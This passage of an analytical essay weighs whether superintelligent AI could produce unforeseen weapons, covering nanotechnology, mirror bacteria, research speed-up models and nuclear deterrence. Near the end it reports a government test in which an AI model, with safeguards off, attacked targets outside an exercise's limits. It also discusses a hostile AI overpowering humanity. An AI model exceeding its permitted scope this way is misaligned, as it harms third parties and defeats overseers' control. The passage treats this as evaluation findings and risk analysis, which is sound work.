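People have already looked for explosives that store more energy per kilogram than chemical ones but less than nuclear ones. Some nuclei can hold extra energy for years, and one form of hafnium stores about 300,000 times as much per kilogram as TNT. In 1999 a group in Texas reported that it had released some of this energy early with X-rays from a dental machine, and the American military took an interest. Other physicists repeated the experiment with much stronger X-rays and saw no effect. A way to release this energy on demand would have been a serious surprise, but physicists had known for decades that the energy was there.

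A repeat of 1938, when a new and accessible source of energy appeared within a few months, therefore looks much less likely now than it did then. An unforeseen weapon today would more likely use known physical effects in a new way.

### Why known laws do not mean known weapons

People can know the laws of physics without knowing everything that follows from them, just as they can know the rules of chess without knowing the best moves. Frank Wilczek, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the force inside nuclei, agrees with Carroll that physicists have a remarkably complete description of how ordinary matter interacts. But in *Four Big Questions with Pretty Good Answers* he says that no one will ever be able to derive "the mechanism of the cell cycle", or most of what interests people in other fields, from the laws of physics.

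Part of the reason is that there are so many possible molecules. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, so a fairly short chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Chemists have made only a tiny fraction of the possible molecules, and biologists do not fully understand the ones in the human body.

People can miss a danger even in things they designed themselves. In January 2018 researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, two related flaws that let one program read another's secrets by exploiting the way processors save time. The flaws affected most modern processors, including some dating from the 1990s. Engineers knew the physics and had designed the circuits, yet almost nobody saw the danger for about twenty years. Dangers that exploit human psychology are even harder to foresee, since nobody has a theory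 that predicts how a crowd will react to a new message.

No computer could check all 10¹³⁰ possible proteins, most of which would do nothing interesting, so even a superintelligence would have to predict which ones were worth trying.

Some agents can also do enormous harm with almost no energy of their own. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. Its descendants get their energy from whatever they consume, and would weigh about a gram after 40 doublings and about a million tonnes after 80 if they did not run out of food first. Computer worms spread in a similar way using other people's machines, and rumours using their attention. The energy table therefore can't be used to estimate how much harm a self-spreading agent could do, which depends on its food, its enemies and how people respond.

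Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, notes that smallpox and the Black Death killed on a vast scale without intelligence. He argues that a hostile superintelligence would not need to invent anything if people left existing dangers in place. As an illustration, he supposes that 3,000 biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilization in any year. Civilization would then have an even chance of surviving 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same yearly chance of ending civilization would shorten that period by only 28 days.

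The 28-day figure comes almost entirely from assuming that the superintelligence is no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers a yearly chance of 5 percent, which, with his 3,000 biologists, would cut the 231 years to about 13. But this doesn't undermine his main point, which is that an unforeseen weapon adds to the danger only to the extent that known weapons would have failed.

### Molecular nanotechnology

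In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines the size of large molecules that would build things by putting reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. Chemists normally mix substances and let the molecules collide at random. Drexler thought these machines could make almost any stable structure, including copies of themselves, and warned that copies which escaped control might consume the living world. People came to call this scenario "grey goo". He later said that factories using this method would not need free-roaming machines that copied themselves.

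Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, objected in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He argued that a machine would have to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction. Because its fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit in the space available and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a molecule by one end and press the other end against the workpiece. He also pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes in cells build molecules precisely without fingers. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon. He added that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as one would like.

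Drexler was right that Smalley had criticized a design Drexler had not proposed, but this did not show that Drexler's own design would work. Neither man had an experiment that could settle the dispute. A 2006 National Research Council review concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate molecular manufacturing might become.

Yudkowsky later made the idea prominent in arguments about AI by using "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines with diamond-like parts, as his example of how a superintelligence might kill everyone. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023) reviewed the research's progress. The main attempt, the Nanofactory Collaboration, began in the early 2000s and hoped to build a desktop factory that would turn simple fuels such as natural gas into diamond-like products. Its leaders, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, planned to be assembling structures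 in parallel by 2023 and selling factories by 2030.

Almost all the project's papers were theoretical, and titotal found that some of its own calculations were discouraging. In one simulation, the best tool failed four times out of five to leave its two carbon atoms on a diamond surface, though according to a later paper it worked every time. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, led the only experimental team. His group gave up on diamond after ten months because the surface is extremely hard to image, and without an image nobody can tell whether the atoms have landed.

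titotal concluded that the field was "fairly dead" and that factories of this kind were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. *grey goo is unlikely*, another sceptical review, asks why tiny machines should outdo living cells. For example, a machine that consisted largely of a rare material would soon run out of it, just as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria.

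Laboratory work has since revived. A reader had told titotal that at least two private companies were working on the problem. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new microscope method from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. The company's researchers fix upright molecules to one surface and use each one both to image a second surface and to change it.

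Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this method to place nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X on a silicon surface at 4 degrees above absolute zero (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). They also joined pairs into chains of four atoms. The four steps in one eight-atom sequence had success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent, so the whole sequence should work about 70 percent of the time if the errors are independent.

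In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tested their tool on a silicon surface they had not prepared in advance. The tool added carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. This supports Smalley's point that putting molecules in the right place is not enough to control the reaction. But when the team redesigned the tool, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, it removed silicon in all 163 attempts. Drexler's side can reasonably argue that chemists may be able to solve such problems one at a time.

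These are the company's own results, and they involve silicon, not diamond. They are very far from a self-copying machine. Even at 97 percent accuracy per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is less than one in a trillion, and a bacterium contains roughly 100 billion atoms. Builders would need much better accuracy, a way to correct mistakes, and vast numbers of tools working at once.

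Such machines are a foreseen weapon, but after forty years of argument it is still unclear whether anyone could build them, and an idea that seems abandoned can be taken up again within three years. A reader of titotal's post sensibly argued that when someone predicts that a particular method will cause disaster and the method turns out not to work, confidence in the disaster should fall at least a little, even if other methods remain. It should fall further if the failed method was supposed to be the most convincing one.

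### Mirror life

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed versions, which contain the same atoms but mirror each other like a pair of gloves. Louis Pasteur demonstrated this in 1848. Living things nearly always use the same version of a given molecule. Their proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and most of their sugars are right-handed. Chemists have made mirror-image molecules for decades, and some look promising as medicines because the body is slow to break them down. Some biologists hoped to eventually build a whole mirror-image cell.

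In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had once hoped to do so but changed their minds because of their own analysis. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and enzymes that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might therefore escape most of its natural enemies at once. It would have less usable food, but the scientists thought a sufficiently robust one might still spread and cause severe infections. They estimated that building one was at least ten years away.

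The 299-page technical report on mirror bacteria relied mainly on existing evidence and established biology, with no new law of physics and hardly any new experiments. In Sinclair-Desgagné's table, a dangerous mirror bacterium was close to an empty box that anyone could have checked. A few people had considered the danger, as a 2010 *Wired* article on whether mirror cells might kill everyone shows. But the danger was not on the usual lists of catastrophic risks, and in 2019 the American government funded early research towards a mirror cell.

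Most specialists now seem to agree that creating a complete mirror organism would be a very bad idea. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone" thinks so. Specialists have found it harder to agree on how to prevent it, because mirror molecules are useful and researchers have to decide how far towards a living cell they may go.

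The scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General warned in 2026 that mirror life could have catastrophic consequences, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news. In July RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone in the world from creating mirror life, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss it. British scientific advisers were less certain about the danger, according to the same report. A mirror bacterium might evade the immune system, but its reversed molecules might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, and nobody can check because nobody has built one.

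Mirror life is better evidence for undiscovered dangers than nanotechnology is. As recently as 2023, most of the specialists best placed to notice this possible catastrophe had not noticed it, although the necessary facts were in textbooks. This is unlikely to be the last such case. However, one case cannot show how many others there are, and nobody has counted the combinations of known facts that specialists examined and found harmless. People also found this danger without help from a superintelligence, apparently years before anyone could create mirror life.

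It is less clear that mirror life would make a good weapon. A bacterium that escaped everyone's immune system would also infect the people who released it, so a government that wanted to win a war would have little use for it. That risk would not deter a group that wanted to end civilization, or an AI system that could manage without people.

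## How much weapons research can be done by thinking alone

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria found the danger mostly by thinking, but building such bacteria would take years of laboratory work. A superintelligence would think much faster than people, so how soon it could have a new weapon depends on how much physical work, such as experiments, the weapon requires.

### Five steps from idea to weapon

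Weapons development has roughly five steps: theory, simulation, experiment, manufacture and testing. Projects often return to an earlier step, for example when an experiment shows that the theory was wrong.

More intelligence speeds up theoretical work more than other parts of weapons research, because theorists need little besides information and time. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor published a method that would let a large enough quantum computer break much of the encryption that protects the internet. He needed no laboratory to find it, but more than thirty years later nobody has announced a quantum computer large enough to use it.

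Simulation also needs little besides computers, but its accuracy depends on the measurements it is based on. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and its laboratories can now check their weapons partly by computer because they have data from more than 1,000 earlier tests. The designer of an unforeseen weapon would have no such data, and a simulation would be least reliable where the weapon differed most from earlier ones.

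Experiments depend on the speed of natural processes. A cell culture does not grow faster because the researcher is more intelligent. Manufacturing takes materials, machines and workers, and it accounted for about 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending. Testing shows whether the weapon works outside the laboratory, and other countries may notice the test.

The steps that intelligence shortens most are also the easiest to hide. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could make significant discoveries inside a data centre with few outward signs. If it could, rival governments might have no warning until someone started building a factory.

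### The speed-up formula

Suppose that thinking takes up a share f of the time a project needs, and that AI makes the thinking s times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster processor will speed up a program. The term 1 − f is the unchanged time for everything other than thinking, and f/s is the time the thinking now takes.

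For example, if eight years of a ten-year project are thinking (f = 0.8) and AI thinks 1,000 times faster, those eight years shrink to about three days. The other two years remain, so the project goes only about 5 times faster. If half the time is thinking (f = 0.5), it goes about 2 times faster. However fast the thinking, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), so a hundredfold speed-up requires at least 99 percent of the time to be thinking.

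The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, but the Manhattan Project built its factories while physicists were still designing the bomb. Faster thinking saves less time when people are mostly waiting for a factory.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the rest of the work takes a fixed amount of time. A better reasoner might need fewer experiments, and robots might run them faster. The last column of this table shows the results if the rest of the work takes only a tenth of the time.

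| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up with thinking 1,000 times faster | Speed-up if the rest also takes a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 20 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 48 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 168 times |
| 99% | 91 times | About 500 times |

In the first row, thinking 1,000 times faster only doubles the speed of the research, while also cutting the other work to a tenth makes the research another ten times faster. A superintelligence's skill at choosing experiments could therefore matter more than how fast it thinks.

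How many experiments a superintelligence could skip depends on what they are for. Researchers run many experiments to test their guesses, and someone who guesses better needs fewer of them. Fission could have been discovered with fewer experiments, since the evidence was already in Fermi's results of 1934. Other experiments measure something that nobody can calculate, such as the number of neutrons that fission releases, and somebody would still have to do those.

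Calculation can sometimes replace a huge number of measurements. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that experimenters would have needed 80 years to match what it did in one year. But AlphaFold learned from protein shapes that experimenters had spent about fifty years working out, and no such data would exist for a physical effect that nobody had discovered.

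Robots are further behind. The same paper compares the general-purpose robots of 2025 to an extremely drunk person, though they were improving fast. But even perfect robots would still have to wait for cells to divide.

### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI is more likely than not to produce a century's worth of technological progress, measured at the average twentieth-century pace, within a decade. That decade would begin soon after AI systems can do as much research as all human researchers together. They think AI is fairly likely to reach that point within ten or twenty years.

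Their calculation uses a standard model from economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. The exponent −2.4 allows for ideas getting harder to find once people have found the easy ones.

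To make progress ten times faster immediately, research effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep up that pace while ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40 percent a year instead of the usual 4 percent. Ten years of that growth multiplies effort by about 29, which brings the total increase to about 620-fold.

AI could supply far more than that, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The cost of running a model of a given quality was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of AI "researchers" could grow 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario has the number growing only fivefold a year. Over ten years it would grow ten-million-fold, which in their model produces more than 300 years of progress.

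Laboratories do not multiply like this, so they also tried splitting research effort into cognitive and physical parts, with an exponent of 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. If the physical part doesn't grow at all, the same method requires cognitive effort to rise roughly 7,000-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold. (Elsewhere the paper puts the increase when computing stops growing at ten billion rather than ten million, which doesn't match its own table, but either number is more than enough.)

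The result depends heavily on how far we assume thinking can replace experiments. If 70 percent of research is thinking, the speed-up formula implies that even infinitely fast thinking makes research only 3.3 times faster. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, a thousandfold increase in cognitive effort makes progress about 38 times faster at first, with no new laboratories, and further increases always help. The two results rest on opposite, extreme assumptions. The formula assumes that thinking can never replace an experiment, while the model assumes that it can always replace a few more.

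They tested a less generous version, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers run out of useful work until the next experiment finishes. With ten million times the effort, progress became only about 13 times faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede in a footnote that their case then "no longer seems clear". The figure of 0.7 is also generous, because it comes from the share of American research spending that goes on labour, which includes the wages of technicians who run experiments.

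MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that their estimate of a century's progress is an average over all fields. Even if medicine made no progress, mathematics, computer science and computational biology might advance enough to bring the average up to a century. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the estimate less informative about weapons. An average of a century could mean several centuries of progress in mathematics and only fifteen years in materials, in which case new ways of breaking codes or attacking computers would come long before new kinds of bomb.

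Pruet and colleagues apply the same idea to a military technology. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting undersea objects ten times faster, and conclude that no government is prepared for "a century of military science occurring every decade". They assume the tenfold speed-up to illustrate the problem, and say that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it.

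### The case that AI will be slower

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as fast as electricity did, a view they set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute). Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners learned to rearrange the whole building around it.

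Narayanan and Kapoor think the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by practising and learning from the results, but this took more than two decades because developers had to make each stage safe before letting the cars do more. New scientific knowledge often requires experiments, sometimes on people, and societies rightly restrict those. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that an AI system cannot remove such limits by improving its own design.

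The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, the strict speed limits and the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. But for weapons, the two parts need to be considered separately, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis.

Many of these delays come from caution, law and habit. A drug company has to satisfy regulators and a hospital has to retrain its staff, but a group planning a catastrophe would do neither. Armies are in between. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the armed services absorb it. But delays that come from nature apply to everyone, including a hostile AI system.

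Kapoor and Narayanan also warn, in a passage that Pruet and colleagues quote, that AI might slow science down. If AI makes good predictions from a wrong theory, researchers may keep the theory longer. This could matter for unforeseen weapons in the strict sense, since people usually discover a new effect when an existing theory fails. An AI system that works this way would be better at exploiting known effects than at finding unknown ones.

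Their essay also predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the outcome is chance. According to Pruet and colleagues, by February 2026 AI systems could forecast world events about as accurately as experts. That is compatible with the prediction, which was that AI would not clearly outperform trained people.

### How far prediction can go

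Some limits on prediction have a mathematical basis. In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty grows exponentially until it swamps the forecast. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give the weather as the classic example. Detailed simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than the historical averages for that place.

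Better measurement helps only a little. In the pinball example, measuring the ball's position 1,000 times more accurately lets a player predict only about four more bounces, however intelligent the player is. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain may also make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.

But a weapon designer does not usually need a detailed forecast. As Heninger and Johnson point out, people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, and a superintelligence might do so better. Engineers design engines that work even though nobody can predict where each gas molecule will go. AI Impacts notes that an AI system could beat people at pinball by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. A weapon designer can similarly avoid weapons that depend on the wind, as the chlorine at Loos did.

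Chaos limits long-term plans more than it limits designs. AI Impacts reports an argument by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that extra skill is most useful for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is still possible. For long-term goals, even the most skilled planner has to rely on rules of thumb. A superintelligence might therefore be much better than people at inventing a weapon but only somewhat better at predicting how a ten-year conflict would end.

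Even a modest advantage in prediction could be enough for an AI to win against humanity. Kaj Sotala reviewed research on human expertise and found limits to prediction, but thought AI could still do substantially better than people. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that these limits would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity.

### What AI systems had done by October 2026

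No superintelligence exists to test either view, but in 2026 AI systems did enough research to show where they get stuck. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the outside world, AI should do best where checking an answer takes little time and few resources, and slow down when the research requires laboratory work.

Mathematics is done almost entirely by thinking. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI says that results without such proofs could contain errors. Even when the computer accepts a proof, a mathematician has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim.

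If most of the results hold up, they will be strong evidence that AI can do original theoretical work at great speed. Until they are checked, the total of 722 manuscripts gives little indication of how many matter. Checking them could take people far longer than the model needed to write them, which would make human review the slow step in the research.

Biology research requires both thinking and laboratory work. In September Anthropic announced that its AI agents had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the company's biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of a certain enzyme. Over 21 hours, 950 agents searched a huge database, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual version of the enzyme.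 Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. If that means two weeks to three months, the agents were roughly 15 to 100 times faster.

Credit for the discovery is disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had studied the same system with colleagues for four years without publishing. They had regularly used Anthropic's models and shared key findings with the models, and he worries that the company trained later models on this work. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. The article adds that a leading mathematician had been using OpenAI's models on a famous problem before OpenAI claimed to have solved it.

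If Mestre's suspicion is right, the finding is much weaker evidence of original reasoning. The laboratory work would remain either way. Anthropic has not worked out what the new system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the research. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing.

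The history of CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing tool, suggests how long the parts of research other than thinking can take. Researchers noticed its repeating DNA in 1987 and turned it into an editing tool in 2012. But some of those 25 years passed because no one had done the necessary thinking. No one reported until 2005 that the DNA between the repeats matched DNA from viruses, a comparison that AI agents could now make in an afternoon.

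*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best experiment on AI and practical laboratory skill. It randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without some of their usual safeguards. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that modelled the work of producing a virus.

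Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks, a difference too small to mean anything. The AI group got further on most of the individual steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people using AI became less convinced over time that it was helping.

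By the time of the trial, AI models had outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, so the trial shows a wide gap between answering questions about an experiment and helping a beginner carry it out. It does not show how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and might benefit more from better ideas. The models tested are more than a year old, and no similar trial of the 2026 models has appeared.

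AI agents have failed at open-ended research even when it required no laboratory. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

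The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents chose sensible ideas but dismissed them after testing them on tiny or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats and continued. A repeat of one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

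The sample is only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kapoor and Narayanan are co-authors, and the result fits their general view, though the team included researchers with other affiliations and released the reviews. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

The speed-up formula does not describe this failure well. Nearly all the work was thinking and computing, so f was close to 1, but working faster didn't help because the agents judged their own results badly. A superintelligence would by definition have better judgment, so the findings of Kirgis and colleagues are evidence of how far the AI systems of mid-2026 were from superintelligence, but little evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

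Computer attacks have the fewest physical bottlenecks of any weapon. An attacker can often test an idea on a copy of the target's software in seconds, and can manufacture the weapon by copying a file. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, evaluated an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of runs the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the limits of the exercise, through software those targets relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3 percent of runs.

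This all happened in a simulation, and the percentages reflect a model's tendency to exceed its instructions as well as its skill. Attacks through trusted software are also already known, so the result isn't evidence of an unforeseen weapon. But it fits the expectation that AI will advance quickly where experiments take very few resources, and a new kind of cyberattack could go from idea to use with few of the delays that slowed the atomic bomb.

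Slow adoption could make such an attack worse, although Narayanan and Kapoor find it reassuring in other fields. AI might write a fix as quickly as it found the flaw, but thousands of organisations would still have to install it, and the attacker could strike before they did.

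## Whether a new weapon could cancel nuclear retaliation

A new kind of cyberattack could do enormous damage without deciding a war between nuclear powers, because the victim might still be able to destroy the attacker's cities. Strategists call this ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack "second-strike capability." Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider nuclear deterrence a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. Each could expect to be destroyed in return if it attacked the other.

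Anyone who claims that a weapon would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all rivals, has to explain how the owner would prevent or survive a nuclear second strike. This is the hardest test to pass, because even if an attack destroys 95 percent of a large arsenal, the remaining weapons can still destroy dozens of the attacker's cities.

### What an attacker would have to do

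In March 2026 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. They described three ways an attacker could cancel a second strike: destroying all the other side's nuclear weapons, blocking the order to retaliate, or shooting down the retaliatory missiles.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Listening for them works better, but the sea distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single one could be disastrous for an attacker. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which move around and hide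 in tunnels and under bridges. A truck that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere in an area of about 700 square kilometres half an hour after a satellite sees it, or in an area four times as large if it can drive twice as fast.

Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

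Missile defence has to find and hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, usually within half an hour, and tell them apart from cheap decoys. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

The attack needs to be extremely reliable because there are so many targets. Suppose there are 100 submarines, trucks and silos, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To raise it to 95 percent, the attacker would need a 99.95 percent chance against each target. The chances might not be independent, since one decoy could fool every sensor. If so, complete success would be more likely than 37 percent, but any failure would probably leave many weapons intact.

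An attacker can practise parts of the attack in peacetime, but nobody can rehearse all of it against the real target without starting a war. A navy can test a new sensor on its own submarines because it knows where they are. It doesn't know where all the enemy's submarines are, so when the sensor detects nothing, the navy can't tell whether the water is empty or the sensor missed a submarine.

### The case that AI could do it

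*Superintelligence Strategy*, by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that AI could produce two levels of "superweapon". A lower-level weapon, such as a cyberattack that wrecks a country's infrastructure, would let its owner dominate other countries without affecting their nuclear weapons. A higher-level weapon would cancel nuclear retaliation and give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power. Examples of the higher level are sensors that can detect submarines throughout the ocean, AI that finds every mobile missile launcher, and a defence system that stops any missiles the enemy has left.

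Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also mention "unknown unknowns" that could undermine stability, which would include unforeseen weapons. But they do so in a single sentence and don't argue how likely such weapons are. They list the foreseen weapons only as possibilities, and do not try to show that any of them would work well enough to cancel retaliation.

Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI give a better reason to worry about methods nobody has thought of. They imagine progress in undersea sensing speeding up tenfold, which would bring sensors by 2040 to the level otherwise expected in 2130. The US Navy is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles into the 2080s. Before the last of them went on its first patrol, sensors would be about fifty years more advanced than any it was expected to face during its service life.

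The example doesn't specify how the new sensors would work, so they could use a method no one has foreseen. That is a realistic kind of surprise, since people already know which tasks a first strike requires. But a century of research might not make submarines easy to find, because seawater will still block radar in 2130. The same AI could also speed up research on hiding submarines.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the obstacle to a first strike has been the expense of doing everything at the necessary scale, not physics. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by automating design, testing and paperwork. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford radar satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines, along with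 tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More precise missiles would allow smaller warheads, which he thinks could reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to order one.

He illustrates this with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. At those prices, one side can easily build more missiles than the other can afford to stop. He then supposes that AI lowers the price of an interceptor to $100,000, which reverses the advantage. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and he predicts a tenfold one. A tenfold reduction would make the interceptor cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and the side building missiles could still add cheap decoys.

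Pimpale relies only on foreseen methods, several of which the United States is already funding. His case is therefore easier to check than a claim about unknown weapons. Other countries could also see the danger coming by watching the satellites and interceptors go up over several years.

### The case against

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon says he thinks AGI is unlikely to make a first strike reliable, because a country that fears one has many ways to respond, even without AGI of its own. It can disconnect its command computers, build decoys and move its launchers at random. If the oceans became transparent, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could put them in Lake Superior, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a country could deliver its weapons some other way. Russia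 is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly out of concern about American missile defences.

Most of these countermeasures work only against methods that defenders have foreseen. A decoy that copies a submarine's sound would not fool a sensor that detects something else, and nobody can build a decoy for an effect they have never heard of. Moving submarines into a lake is a more general defense, since it protects them from anything that has to follow them through the sea. None of these measures would stop an attacker from brainwashing leaders, and Fearon has no answer to that.

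Fearon's argument about testing covers unforeseen methods much better, because it applies however the sensors and weapons work. A first strike consists of thousands of uncertain steps that nobody has carried out together, so he doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, goes further and argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine the data from all the sensors. Winter-Levy does not go that far, and Geist's argument would not apply to a method that needed far less data.

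Winter-Levy and Lalwani concentrate on the person who would have to give the order. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe this, believe that the system had seen through every Chinese decoy, and then launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on the strength of it. Winter-Levy points out that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to attack the Soviet Union. (For the first year or so it had only a handful of bombs, which makes the example a little less impressive.)

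Their discussion of submarines explicitly sets aside methods that nobody can anticipate. Their argument about doubt still applies to those methods, perhaps with more force, because a president would have less reason to trust a weapon based on unfamiliar science. But the argument assumes that leaders will be cautious. Leaders have gone to war on bad intelligence before, and an AI system that had been right about everything else for five years might be very persuasive.

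How much of the arsenal an attacker has to destroy is also a political question. Most academic specialists think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be so terrible that having destroyed the rest would hardly matter. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, a view known as damage limitation. An imperfect weapon could still make leaders who hold this view bolder in a crisis.

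### How quickly the other side can respond

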